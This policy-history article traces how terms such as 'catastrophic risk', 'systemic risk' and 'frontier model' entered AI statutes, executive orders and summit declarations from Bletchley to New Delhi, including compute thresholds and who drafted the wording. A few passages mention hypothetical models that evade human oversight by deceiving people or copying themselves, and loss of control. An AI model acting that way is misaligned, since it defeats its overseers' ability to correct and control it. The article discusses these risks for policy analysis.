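# Catastrophic-risk terms in AI laws and official government texts since 2023

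## The terms, and the kinds of official text that use them

Since 2023, governments have used a few terms in summit declarations, executive orders and statutes to describe very large harms from artificial intelligence (AI) and the AI models that might cause them. The best known are "catastrophic risk", "systemic risk" and "frontier model". Before the present worry about AI, officials mostly used the two risk terms for pandemics, asteroids, banks and social media. The European Union's AI Act now uses "systemic risk" to determine which AI models carry the heaviest duties, and laws in California, New York and Illinois use "catastrophic risk" in a similar way.

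During 2024 and 2025, many governments began to speak less about the dangers of AI and more about investment and national advantage. People disagree about whether the terms for these dangers survived that change, either as wording or as law. To judge this, readers need to know something about what the terms meant before and what effect different kinds of official text can have.

### What the terms meant before 2023

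The term "global catastrophic risk" comes from a branch of risk studies that took shape in the 2000s. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) collected essays by 25 experts on dangers that could cause death and destruction worldwide. These dangers already included "general artificial intelligence". Baum (2009) noted in a review that thirteen chapters each covered one risk, grouped under nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts.

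Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* does not define the term sharply but gives two reference points, which the Future of Humanity Institute's page for the book repeats. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, would be too small to count. One that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would count, even if some region of the world escaped. The book leaves open how to classify disasters between the two. California's legislators later dropped the word "global" and set the damage figure in their definition of catastrophic risk at about $1 billion, a tenth of the loss the book treats as too small.

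"Existential risk" is the more extreme term. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) traces its academic use to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He meant an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A misguided world government could qualify even if humanity survived.

Both terms entered American law before the AI debate of 2023. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022, and it became law that December. The U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Congress left out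 the second half of Bostrom's idea, which covers outcomes where humanity survives but has no worthwhile future.

The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), covered events that might "harm, set back, or destroy" civilization. Congress later removed "destroy" from that definition. It also widened the accompanying definition of a "threat" to include the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, a lower bar than harm to civilization as a whole.

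The statute's list of example threats does not name AI. It includes pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs did name AI in its report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), as a technology that people might abuse with catastrophic results. In the first assessment under the Act, Willis and colleagues interpreted "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology.

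"Systemic risk" has a separate history in finance, where it means the danger that one failure spreads until the whole system stops working, as nearly happened in 2008. The EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board after that crisis. The Board's founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), as amended in 2019, defines the term as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the real economy and the internal market.

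"Systemic risk" had lost some of that core meaning by 2022, when the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Article 34 of the act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with over 45 million users in the EU, to assess "any systemic risks in the Union" from the design, functioning or use of their services. The act lists areas of harm, beginning with illegal content, instead of defining the term. Here a risk is systemic mainly because the service is so big. The AI Act later used the term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, which is closer to this sense than to the one used in banking.

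The terms for the models themselves are newer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The EU's "general-purpose AI model" covers roughly the same ground. "Frontier model" is narrower, meaning one of the most capable general models of its time. These terms are hard to define in a statute. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) cautioned that "broad" data and a "wide range" of tasks may be too vague for a regulatory definition, and legislators wanted a numerical criterion.

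### Counting operations

They settled on compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a model falls under a rule. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) justifies this measure on the grounds that larger training runs have produced more capable models, which bring more risk. Attackers as well as defenders can use some of these models' abilities, such as automated hacking, and more people come to rely on the models, so failures do more harm.

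A standard approximation gives the figure:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to correct the model.

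At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is well above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10^25, but only about a third of the American threshold, 10^26, used in President Biden's 2023 executive order and the later state laws. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a similar training budget, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model.

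Total parameter counts can be misleading, though, because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. Only that fraction enters the formula. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters in total, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Its training took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, far below the European line. Someone who put all 400 billion parameters into the formula would get about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the line.

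An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two methods for calculating training compute, one based on the model's architecture and the other on hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. *Thomson* (2026) shows a developer applying the guidelines. In one small training stage, 8 chips ran for 900 seconds at 30% of a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, for a total of 4.86 × 10^18 operations. All the stages of the larger Thomson model took about 4.6 × 10^23. Even if every chip had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23, and the developers concluded that the stricter EU duties did not apply.

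The tenfold gap between the two thresholds substantially affects how many models each one covers. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates that a training run costs very roughly $10 million at the European threshold and $100 million at the American one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 by April 2025, and two had passed 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 and 81, respectively. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which counts only notable models, projected ten above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If forecasts like these are even roughly right, a fixed threshold that covered only a handful of exceptional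 models when legislators chose it will cover many ordinary ones a few years later, unless someone revises it.

### A ladder of official texts

The same phrase can bind a company or nobody, depending on the kind of text it appears in. The table lists these kinds of text from least to most binding.

| Kind of text | What it can do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Records what governments agree on; creates no duty that a court would enforce | Neglect, or a new declaration |
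| Executive order | Directs federal agencies; reaches companies only through powers the president already has | The signature of a later president |
| Finding or recital | Gives the legislators' reasons; helps judges and regulators interpret the rest of the law | Amendment or repeal |
| Statutory definition | Fixes the meaning of a word wherever the law uses it | Amendment or repeal |
| Operative duty with a penalty | Obliges someone to act, or pay | Amendment, repeal, a court ruling or, for a US state law, preemption (a federal law that overrides it) |

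This ranking is imperfect, since an executive order can set agencies to work the day it is signed and a recital cannot. Executive orders rank lower because one person can revoke them, whereas a recital lasts as long as the law that contains it.

Some texts fall between these levels of legal force. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, for example, are not legally binding, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains, but the EU's AI Office bases its enforcement of the Act on them. A developer who ignores them breaks no law by doing so, but takes a risk. The Senate committee report that named AI in 2022 has less force, because it is only evidence of what some senators had in mind and Congress never enacted it.

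### Four tests

Position on the ladder doesn't determine how much a term matters in a particular text. Four tests help to judge that: whether the term appears, whether the text defines it, whether a duty depends on it (so that removing the term would change what somebody has to do), and whether anyone has used it in a company's filing, a regulator's warning, a fine or a court ruling. A text can pass the early tests and fail the later ones, as the laws from before 2023 show.

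The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act easily passes the first two tests, but passes the third only for the government itself. The Secretary of Homeland Security must report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risk every ten years, with expert estimates for the next 30 years, and must add plans for catastrophic incidents to the federal government's emergency plans. The Act requires nothing of AI developers, and the Senate committee agreed with the Congressional Budget Office that the bill contained no mandates on the private sector.

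The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the first assessment from RAND, a research organisation. According to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, the department published it around the start of November 2024, some ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress. Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and found little empirical evidence for judging it. They listed a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist among the possible ways to reduce the risk. But they state that their findings do not necessarily reflect the department's policy, so the one clear official use of the term is in a study that the government paid for but did not have to adopt.

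In finance, "systemic risk" has a definition and a body to apply it, the European Systemic Risk Board, but the board's powers are modest. It can identify systemic risks, issue warnings and recommend remedies, but it cannot fine a bank. In September 2022, for instance, it issued a general warning about the EU's financial system.

The Digital Services Act, by contrast, has no real definition of systemic risk but imposes a heavy duty. Platforms must assess their systemic risks at least once a year and reduce them, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The term is in regular use as a result, though it is unclear how much this achieves. A loose term seems able to generate many documents without much agreement on what counts as a risk. The European Board for Digital Services must publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks, and *Identifying and assessing systemic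 risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview as largely a descriptive compilation that fails to deliver the risk-based approach the law calls for.

### The turn toward competitiveness

The tone of AI policy changed in stages after these terms came into use. An early sign was the US Senate's bipartisan roadmap of May 2024, titled "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence". Its first recommendation was a target of at least $32 billion for non-defence AI innovation, according to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024). The association represents researchers who stood to gain from the money and read the roadmap with that in mind, but the order of the recommendations is clear. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, delivered a report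 to the European Commission that blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's lag in technology.

The shift became clear early in 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his new term and, three days later, signed another on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In February France hosted the "AI Action Summit", part of a series that Britain had begun in 2023 with the "AI Safety Summit". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI.

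The two ways of talking overlapped, however. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules with special requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes the framework's aim as keeping the lead in AI with the United States and its allies. Biden's 2023 order had used the same threshold to identify potentially dangerous models.

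## Who carried the terms from research papers and campaigns into official drafts

Governments rarely record who suggested a word to them, so tracing how "frontier" or "catastrophic" reached an official draft requires indirect evidence: matching wording, lists of a bill's sponsors, lobbying filings, testimony, and the careers of people who advised the drafters. Matching wording is usually the strongest evidence, but two texts can match because both copied a third. A lobbying filing typically gives a client, a bill number and a sum of money, but not the phrases the client wanted. Testimony shows what legislators heard, often after a draft already existed. An adviser's career shows only that they had the chance to influence a text.

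### How Britain came to adopt "frontier AI"

The terms are easiest to trace in London in 2023. On 6 July Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, and 23 co-authors released *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities harmful enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. They wrote "could" because they wanted developers to take precautions before anyone knew whether a model had such abilities.

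In GovAI's summary of *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and two co-authors changed the wording slightly, writing that frontier models could have "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". They also asked how their proposed rules would fit with the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that April with £100 million in funding.

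On 7 September the government renamed this body the Frontier AI Taskforce. UKTN, a technology news site, reported the change in *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023), which gave a definition of frontier AI that matches GovAI's summary for 20 consecutive words. Chance does not plausibly explain a match that long. The summary uses the taskforce's old name, so it was almost certainly written first. UKTN did not credit the definition to anyone and probably took it from a government announcement.

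Twelve days later a minister told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's work on systems that could pose "significant risks to public safety and global security". This statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), no longer describes the threat as "severe" but still pairs public safety with global security.

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that Divya Siddarth, one of the July paper's 24 authors, would join on secondment. It had also hired researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, recalled that the department had only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. A department with so little expertise of its own was likely to pick up the vocabulary of the people it brought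 in, though the progress report does not show which of them proposed the name.

By the end of October 2023, the UK government had dropped danger from its definition of frontier AI. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting at Bletchley Park that November, described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, used the same wording, which the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) called "the government's chosen definition".

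The new wording closely resembles a definition that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave when they founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on 26 July. *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum* defines frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and "can perform a wide variety of tasks".

| Date in 2023 | Who used the definition | What makes a model "frontier" | Is danger part of the test? |
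|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | *Frontier AI Regulation* | It is highly capable and could have dangerous abilities | Yes |
| 26 July | Frontier Model Forum | It exceeds the most advanced existing models | No |
| 7 September | UKTN, on the renamed taskforce | It is highly capable and could have dangerous abilities | Yes |
| October | UK government | It matches or exceeds today's most advanced models | No |

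Britain's main change to the Forum's definition was to add "match". Read literally, the Forum's definition covers only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, so it excludes every existing model. With "match" added, the British definition also covers the models then behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The government acknowledged that it had built on definitions "used by various civil society and corporate actors", but did not name those actors.

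The companies may not have invented this approach either. Some of the July paper's authors preferred to define the frontier by capability, because a regulator could then apply the rules without first judging how dangerous a model was. The paper also cited *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, an earlier paper that compared new models with the most capable existing ones.

Once danger was no longer part of the definition, the government had to describe the risks separately. It grouped them under misuse and loss of control, and included some specialised systems, such as models for bioengineering, which the July paper had left to other rules.

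### What the companies contributed

Researchers and companies are hard to treat as rival sources because some people belonged to both groups. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft co-wrote the July paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, and its acknowledgements include Jack Clark of Anthropic. OpenAI posted the paper on its website. Within three weeks, all four companies had founded the Forum. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) lists sharing knowledge with policymakers among the Forum's aims. Confino wrote in the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be* (2023) that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby.

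The July paper itself warned that rules informed by company experts could end up favouring industry at society's expense, and its GovAI summary called suspicion of its own work "healthy".

The companies more clearly influenced the form of the later duties. In September 2023 Anthropic published a "Responsible Scaling Policy", promising stronger safeguards as its models reached certain capability levels. A month later the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out nine practices for developers, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI then published a "Preparedness Framework", and Google DeepMind published a "Frontier Safety Framework".

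These terms reappear in SB 53, a California law passed in 2025. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes amendments that would require developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeded them. The committee took the idea from a working group set up by Governor Gavin Newsom, so the companies' influence was indirect. The final statute calls the required document a "frontier AI framework".

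Legislators had a practical reason to borrow from the companies, since a statute can hold a company to a voluntary policy that it could otherwise abandon whenever it likes. In *SB 1047* (2024), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the risk assessments in the earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, as close to what developers "already claim to implement". But borrowing meant that the companies had largely decided what such policies look like.

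### Who sponsored the state bills

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that backs it and often helps to draft it, while the legislator is the "author". Senator Scott Wiener authored SB 1047 and SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed three sponsors for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm; Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI. For SB 53, the committee listed the Secure AI Project instead of the Action Fund, and the other two sponsors were the same.

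No AI company appears on either list, and industry trade associations opposed both bills. This is good evidence that advocates got the California bills started, but weaker evidence that they chose particular words. Companies also changed the text. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), Anthropic requested the most significant amendment to SB 1047, which allowed the state to sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The amendment weakened enforcement a good deal but kept the term "critical harm".

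In New York, a bill's "sponsors" are legislators. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Unlike California's label, New York's doesn't identify the outside groups that supported the bill or suggested its wording.

The definition of a foundation model in California's SB 53 closely follows the one in Stanford's 2021 report, but adds that the model must be designed for general output.

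The thresholds in SB 1047 are also similar to figures in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. In the paper, Anderljung and his co-authors had floated an exemption for models below 10^26 operations and estimated that a training run of that size would cost around $100 million or more. But President Biden's order had used 10^26 in the meantime, so California's drafters may have taken the figure from the order rather than from the paper.

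### Why "catastrophic" and not "extinction"

The best-known campaign text of 2023 used the word "extinction", which is stronger than the terms in the laws that followed. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center also had access to officials. The Frontier AI Taskforce named it as a partner that September, and the Center's Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 the following year.

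The word "extinction" appeared mostly in explanations of official rules rather than in the rules themselves. Staff opened the committee analysis of SB 1047 with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "human extinction", and repeated the phrase in their own assessment of the bill. The bill's definition of critical harm instead covered mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, caused in listed ways such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

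Drafters have said little about why they chose terms broader than "extinction", though some reasons seem likely. A court can count deaths and financial losses after a disaster, but no court would remain after human extinction. A law limited to extinction would also exclude a pandemic that killed millions. "Severe" had a practical advantage too, because Anderljung and his co-authors suggested measuring severity on a scale like the one in the UK's National Risk Register, which officials already used for floods and terrorism.

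The milder words also spared officials from taking sides. The UK government's discussion paper reported that many experts worried about a "permanent and catastrophic" loss of control over AI, while many others thought it very unlikely. The paper carried a disclaimer that it did not represent government policy. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* dismissed the idea of AI wiping out humanity as imaginary and pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination. A wider group accepted "catastrophic". Even Newsom, when he vetoed SB 1047, agreed that California could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting.

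### Did security officials already have the words?

In a third account, advocates and companies mattered less because lawmakers and security officials already used some of the terms. Congress had defined global catastrophic risk in 2022, before the extinction statement and the July paper. The phrase "chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear", which appears in the definitions of both California bills, is standard among defence officials. The British taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. The taskforce also worked with RAND, which later wrote the first American assessment of catastrophic risks.

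This explains the list of harms fairly well, but not the word "frontier", which in Britain traces back to the Forum and the July paper by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and their co-authors (2023). Even here the groups overlap, since the paper was republished by the Center for a New American Security, a defence-policy think tank where Anderljung also had a post. Most likely, security officials already had categories for the harms, researchers and companies supplied a name for the models, and advocates found legislators willing to combine the two in a bill.

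### The dispute over "frontier"

Some scholars think governments should have rejected the term "frontier AI". In a 2024 article on the term's harms, Gina Helfrich criticised it as a metaphor that serves the industry. A frontier suggests open land and the pioneers who reach it first. Applied to AI, the word can make a few companies look like explorers and their progress look inevitable. It also draws attention to the next model instead of the systems that already harm people.

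*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 69 terms for advanced AI, supports the premise that even a seemingly neutral definition picks out one feature of the technology as the important one, which affects which policies seem natural. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) made a related point about the term "AI", arguing that rules should match particular systems and the harms they cause. For example, an algorithm that sets prices can hurt consumers even if it is far less advanced than frontier systems.

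Defenders reply that the law needs some name for the most capable models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, recommends "frontier AI" for work on the most advanced models at a given time, but cautions that governance should cover other models too. A narrow category also puts the costs on the largest developers rather than on small companies and universities. That counts against the charge that the term simply serves industry, though licensing, which the July paper considered, could entrench the companies that obtained licences.

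The reply is a better argument for having a category than for calling it "frontier". SB 1047 had "frontier" in its title, but its duties applied to "covered models", a neutral label that served the same legal purpose. The metaphor therefore seems to matter more in speeches and summit papers than in a statute that defines the category itself.

The definition of a term can stop matching what the word means. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that if "frontier" means "dangerous", it will eventually include models far behind the best. A fixed compute threshold has the same defect. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts a similar problem in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

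## What the summit declarations said, from Bletchley to New Delhi

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to use the word "frontier", which critics later objected to. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and a smaller group of governments signed another text in Paris in November 2026. Because a declaration needs the consent of everyone who signs it, the series is a good record of the words governments would accept together, but much weaker evidence of what they did afterwards.

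The table counts each appearance of the exact word or phrase in the body of the English text, including in names such as "Frontier AI Safety Commitments". It excludes titles, lists of signatories and near-synonyms such as "serious".

| Text | "Catastrophic" | "Severe" | "Frontier" | "Loss of control" | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 28 countries and the EU |
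| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 0 | 8 | 13 | 0 | 27 countries and the EU |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 16 companies at first |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61 countries at first |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund |
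| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 9 countries and 9 companies |

### From "catastrophic" to "severe"

The word "catastrophic" appears only once in the summit declarations. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The United States and China both accepted that sentence. The governments also adopted Britain's definition of frontier AI, so a definition close to the Frontier Model Forum's became common diplomatic language.

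The Bletchley Declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" rather than "loss of control". The UK government, which hosted the summit, had used the stronger phrase beforehand when it listed "misuse, loss of control and societal harms" as the risks for discussion. The agreed wording is vague enough to cover both a model that misreads an instruction and one that resists being switched off. The declaration does not show who wanted the softer phrase, but all 28 countries were able to sign it.

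At Bletchley, the governments asked little of AI developers or themselves. They said that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be transparent about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities. The governments resolved to cooperate, to build policies suited to national circumstances and to support research.

The Seoul summit produced three texts in two days. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), ten national leaders and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". They used "frontier" in only one sentence, about the responsibility of developers. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), from the ministers who met the next day, went much further. It replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and gave two examples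 of possible severe risks. One is a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The other, which describes a loss of control without using the phrase, is a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The ministers relied more on "severe" than on "catastrophic", though it sounds milder. They planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe if not reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. In its announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

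China did not join the ministerial statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit*. Brazil and Ireland, which had also been at Bletchley, did not sign either, while Mexico and New Zealand did. A missing signature is weak evidence about the wording, because governments stay away from meetings for many reasons. India's signature is more informative, given what India published as host two years later.

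### What sixteen companies promised

The third Seoul text came from companies. The copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists 16, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer whose government had not signed the ministerial statement. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024).

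Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become "intolerable", give examples, and explain how the company would keep its models below those thresholds. A company that could not do this for a model would not develop or deploy it at all. The companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". There was therefore no common measure of "severe", and a risk that one developer considered intolerable could be acceptable to another.

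The commitments changed what companies published. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%. Many promises were so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would decide or check later whether it had kept its word. The evaluators' criteria are stricter than anything the companies signed, so a low score does not mean that a company breached the commitments, but it suggests how much a company can leave open while complying with them.

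### Paris and New Delhi

The summits' names changed along with their subject, from the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to the "AI Seoul Summit", the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. At the Paris meeting in February 2025, governments issued a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Its priorities included wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, jobs, and AI's energy use. The word "safe" appeared as one adjective in a list. Near the end, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, without repeating what they covered.

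The Paris statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to discuss by then. Outside the summits, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds, which it describes in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. No government broke an obligation by arriving in Paris without proposals, since the ministers had stated only an "ambition". The Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classed the Paris statement, too, as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument.

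The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit declaration. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that neither government immediately explained why. AL24 News's *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed both refusals to national interests and regulatory concerns, but the two governments' objections differed. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The American position came mainly from Vice President JD Vance, who told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

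Britain objected publicly that the Paris text contained too little about one kind of danger, while the United States wanted less talk of danger and less regulation. Critics could fairly doubt the British explanation, since refusing alongside Washington also had diplomatic advantages. But the two refusals are poor evidence that both governments had lost interest in catastrophic risk, because the text had dropped the catastrophic-risk terms before either government declined to sign it.

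The declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026) went further in the same direction. It contains none of the four terms, nor the words "risk" and "safety", and uses "voluntary" ten times. The signatories wrote about affordable access, skills, energy efficiency and the spread of successful applications. The passage closest to the earlier subject of risk is about "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", and it recommends technical solutions, industry-led voluntary measures and policies that enable innovation.

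On 10 February, nine days before the summit adopted its declaration, the Council of the EU circulated a revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), that is almost identical to the final text. This suggests that no large country had the risk language removed at the last minute. If there was a dispute over that language, it ended before the draft circulated.

The United States, the United Kingdom and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with Russia, Iran and most of Europe. The embassy copy lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. Britain accepted this text a year after refusing another for saying too little about security, even though the new one said even less about danger. Signing such a document seems to mean little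 more than that a government found nothing in it to object to.

The word "frontier" still appeared in New Delhi, but in a separate company pledge. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported on the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, under which developers would share aggregated data on how people use AI and test their models in more languages. The term now referred to the companies with the most useful data, rather than those whose models might be dangerous, as it had in Seoul.

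Observers broadly agree on how the summits' focus changed but sometimes misremember where it started. In the Carnegie Endowment collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh traces a path from the "existential risks" of frontier AI at Bletchley, through networks of safety institutes in Seoul and public-interest projects in Paris, to adoption and development in New Delhi. This describes the agendas fairly, but the word "existential" is not in the Bletchley Declaration. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) groups Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as meetings that emphasised frontier risks, although the Paris text belongs with New Delhi's. The change also benefited many of the countries that joined late, because a government with few data centres and no frontier developer has more to say about access to AI than about the thresholds at which a Californian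 company should stop training.

### The report that kept the vocabulary

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, did not change when the declarations did. It reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI and is written by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The ministers in Seoul noted its interim version and looked forward to the full one. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

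Both editions sort the dangers into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. They list loss of control, the phrase governments avoided at Bletchley, under malfunctions. It means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The experts report wide disagreement about how likely this is. "Systemic risks" has a looser meaning here than in the EU's AI Act. The 2025 edition uses the term for broad effects on society, such as disruption of the labour market, dependence on a few companies, and environmental damage, whether or not they come from the most capable models.

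Some 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominated members of the report's advisory panel, which makes it an officially sponsored text. Its continued publication is evidence that governments would still fund and help organise work on these risks during the years when they left them out of declarations, but not that they endorsed the findings. The writers controlled the content, and a notice in the report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government. Experts can keep these terms in use this way because no government has to sign each sentence.

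### The G7 and the United Nations

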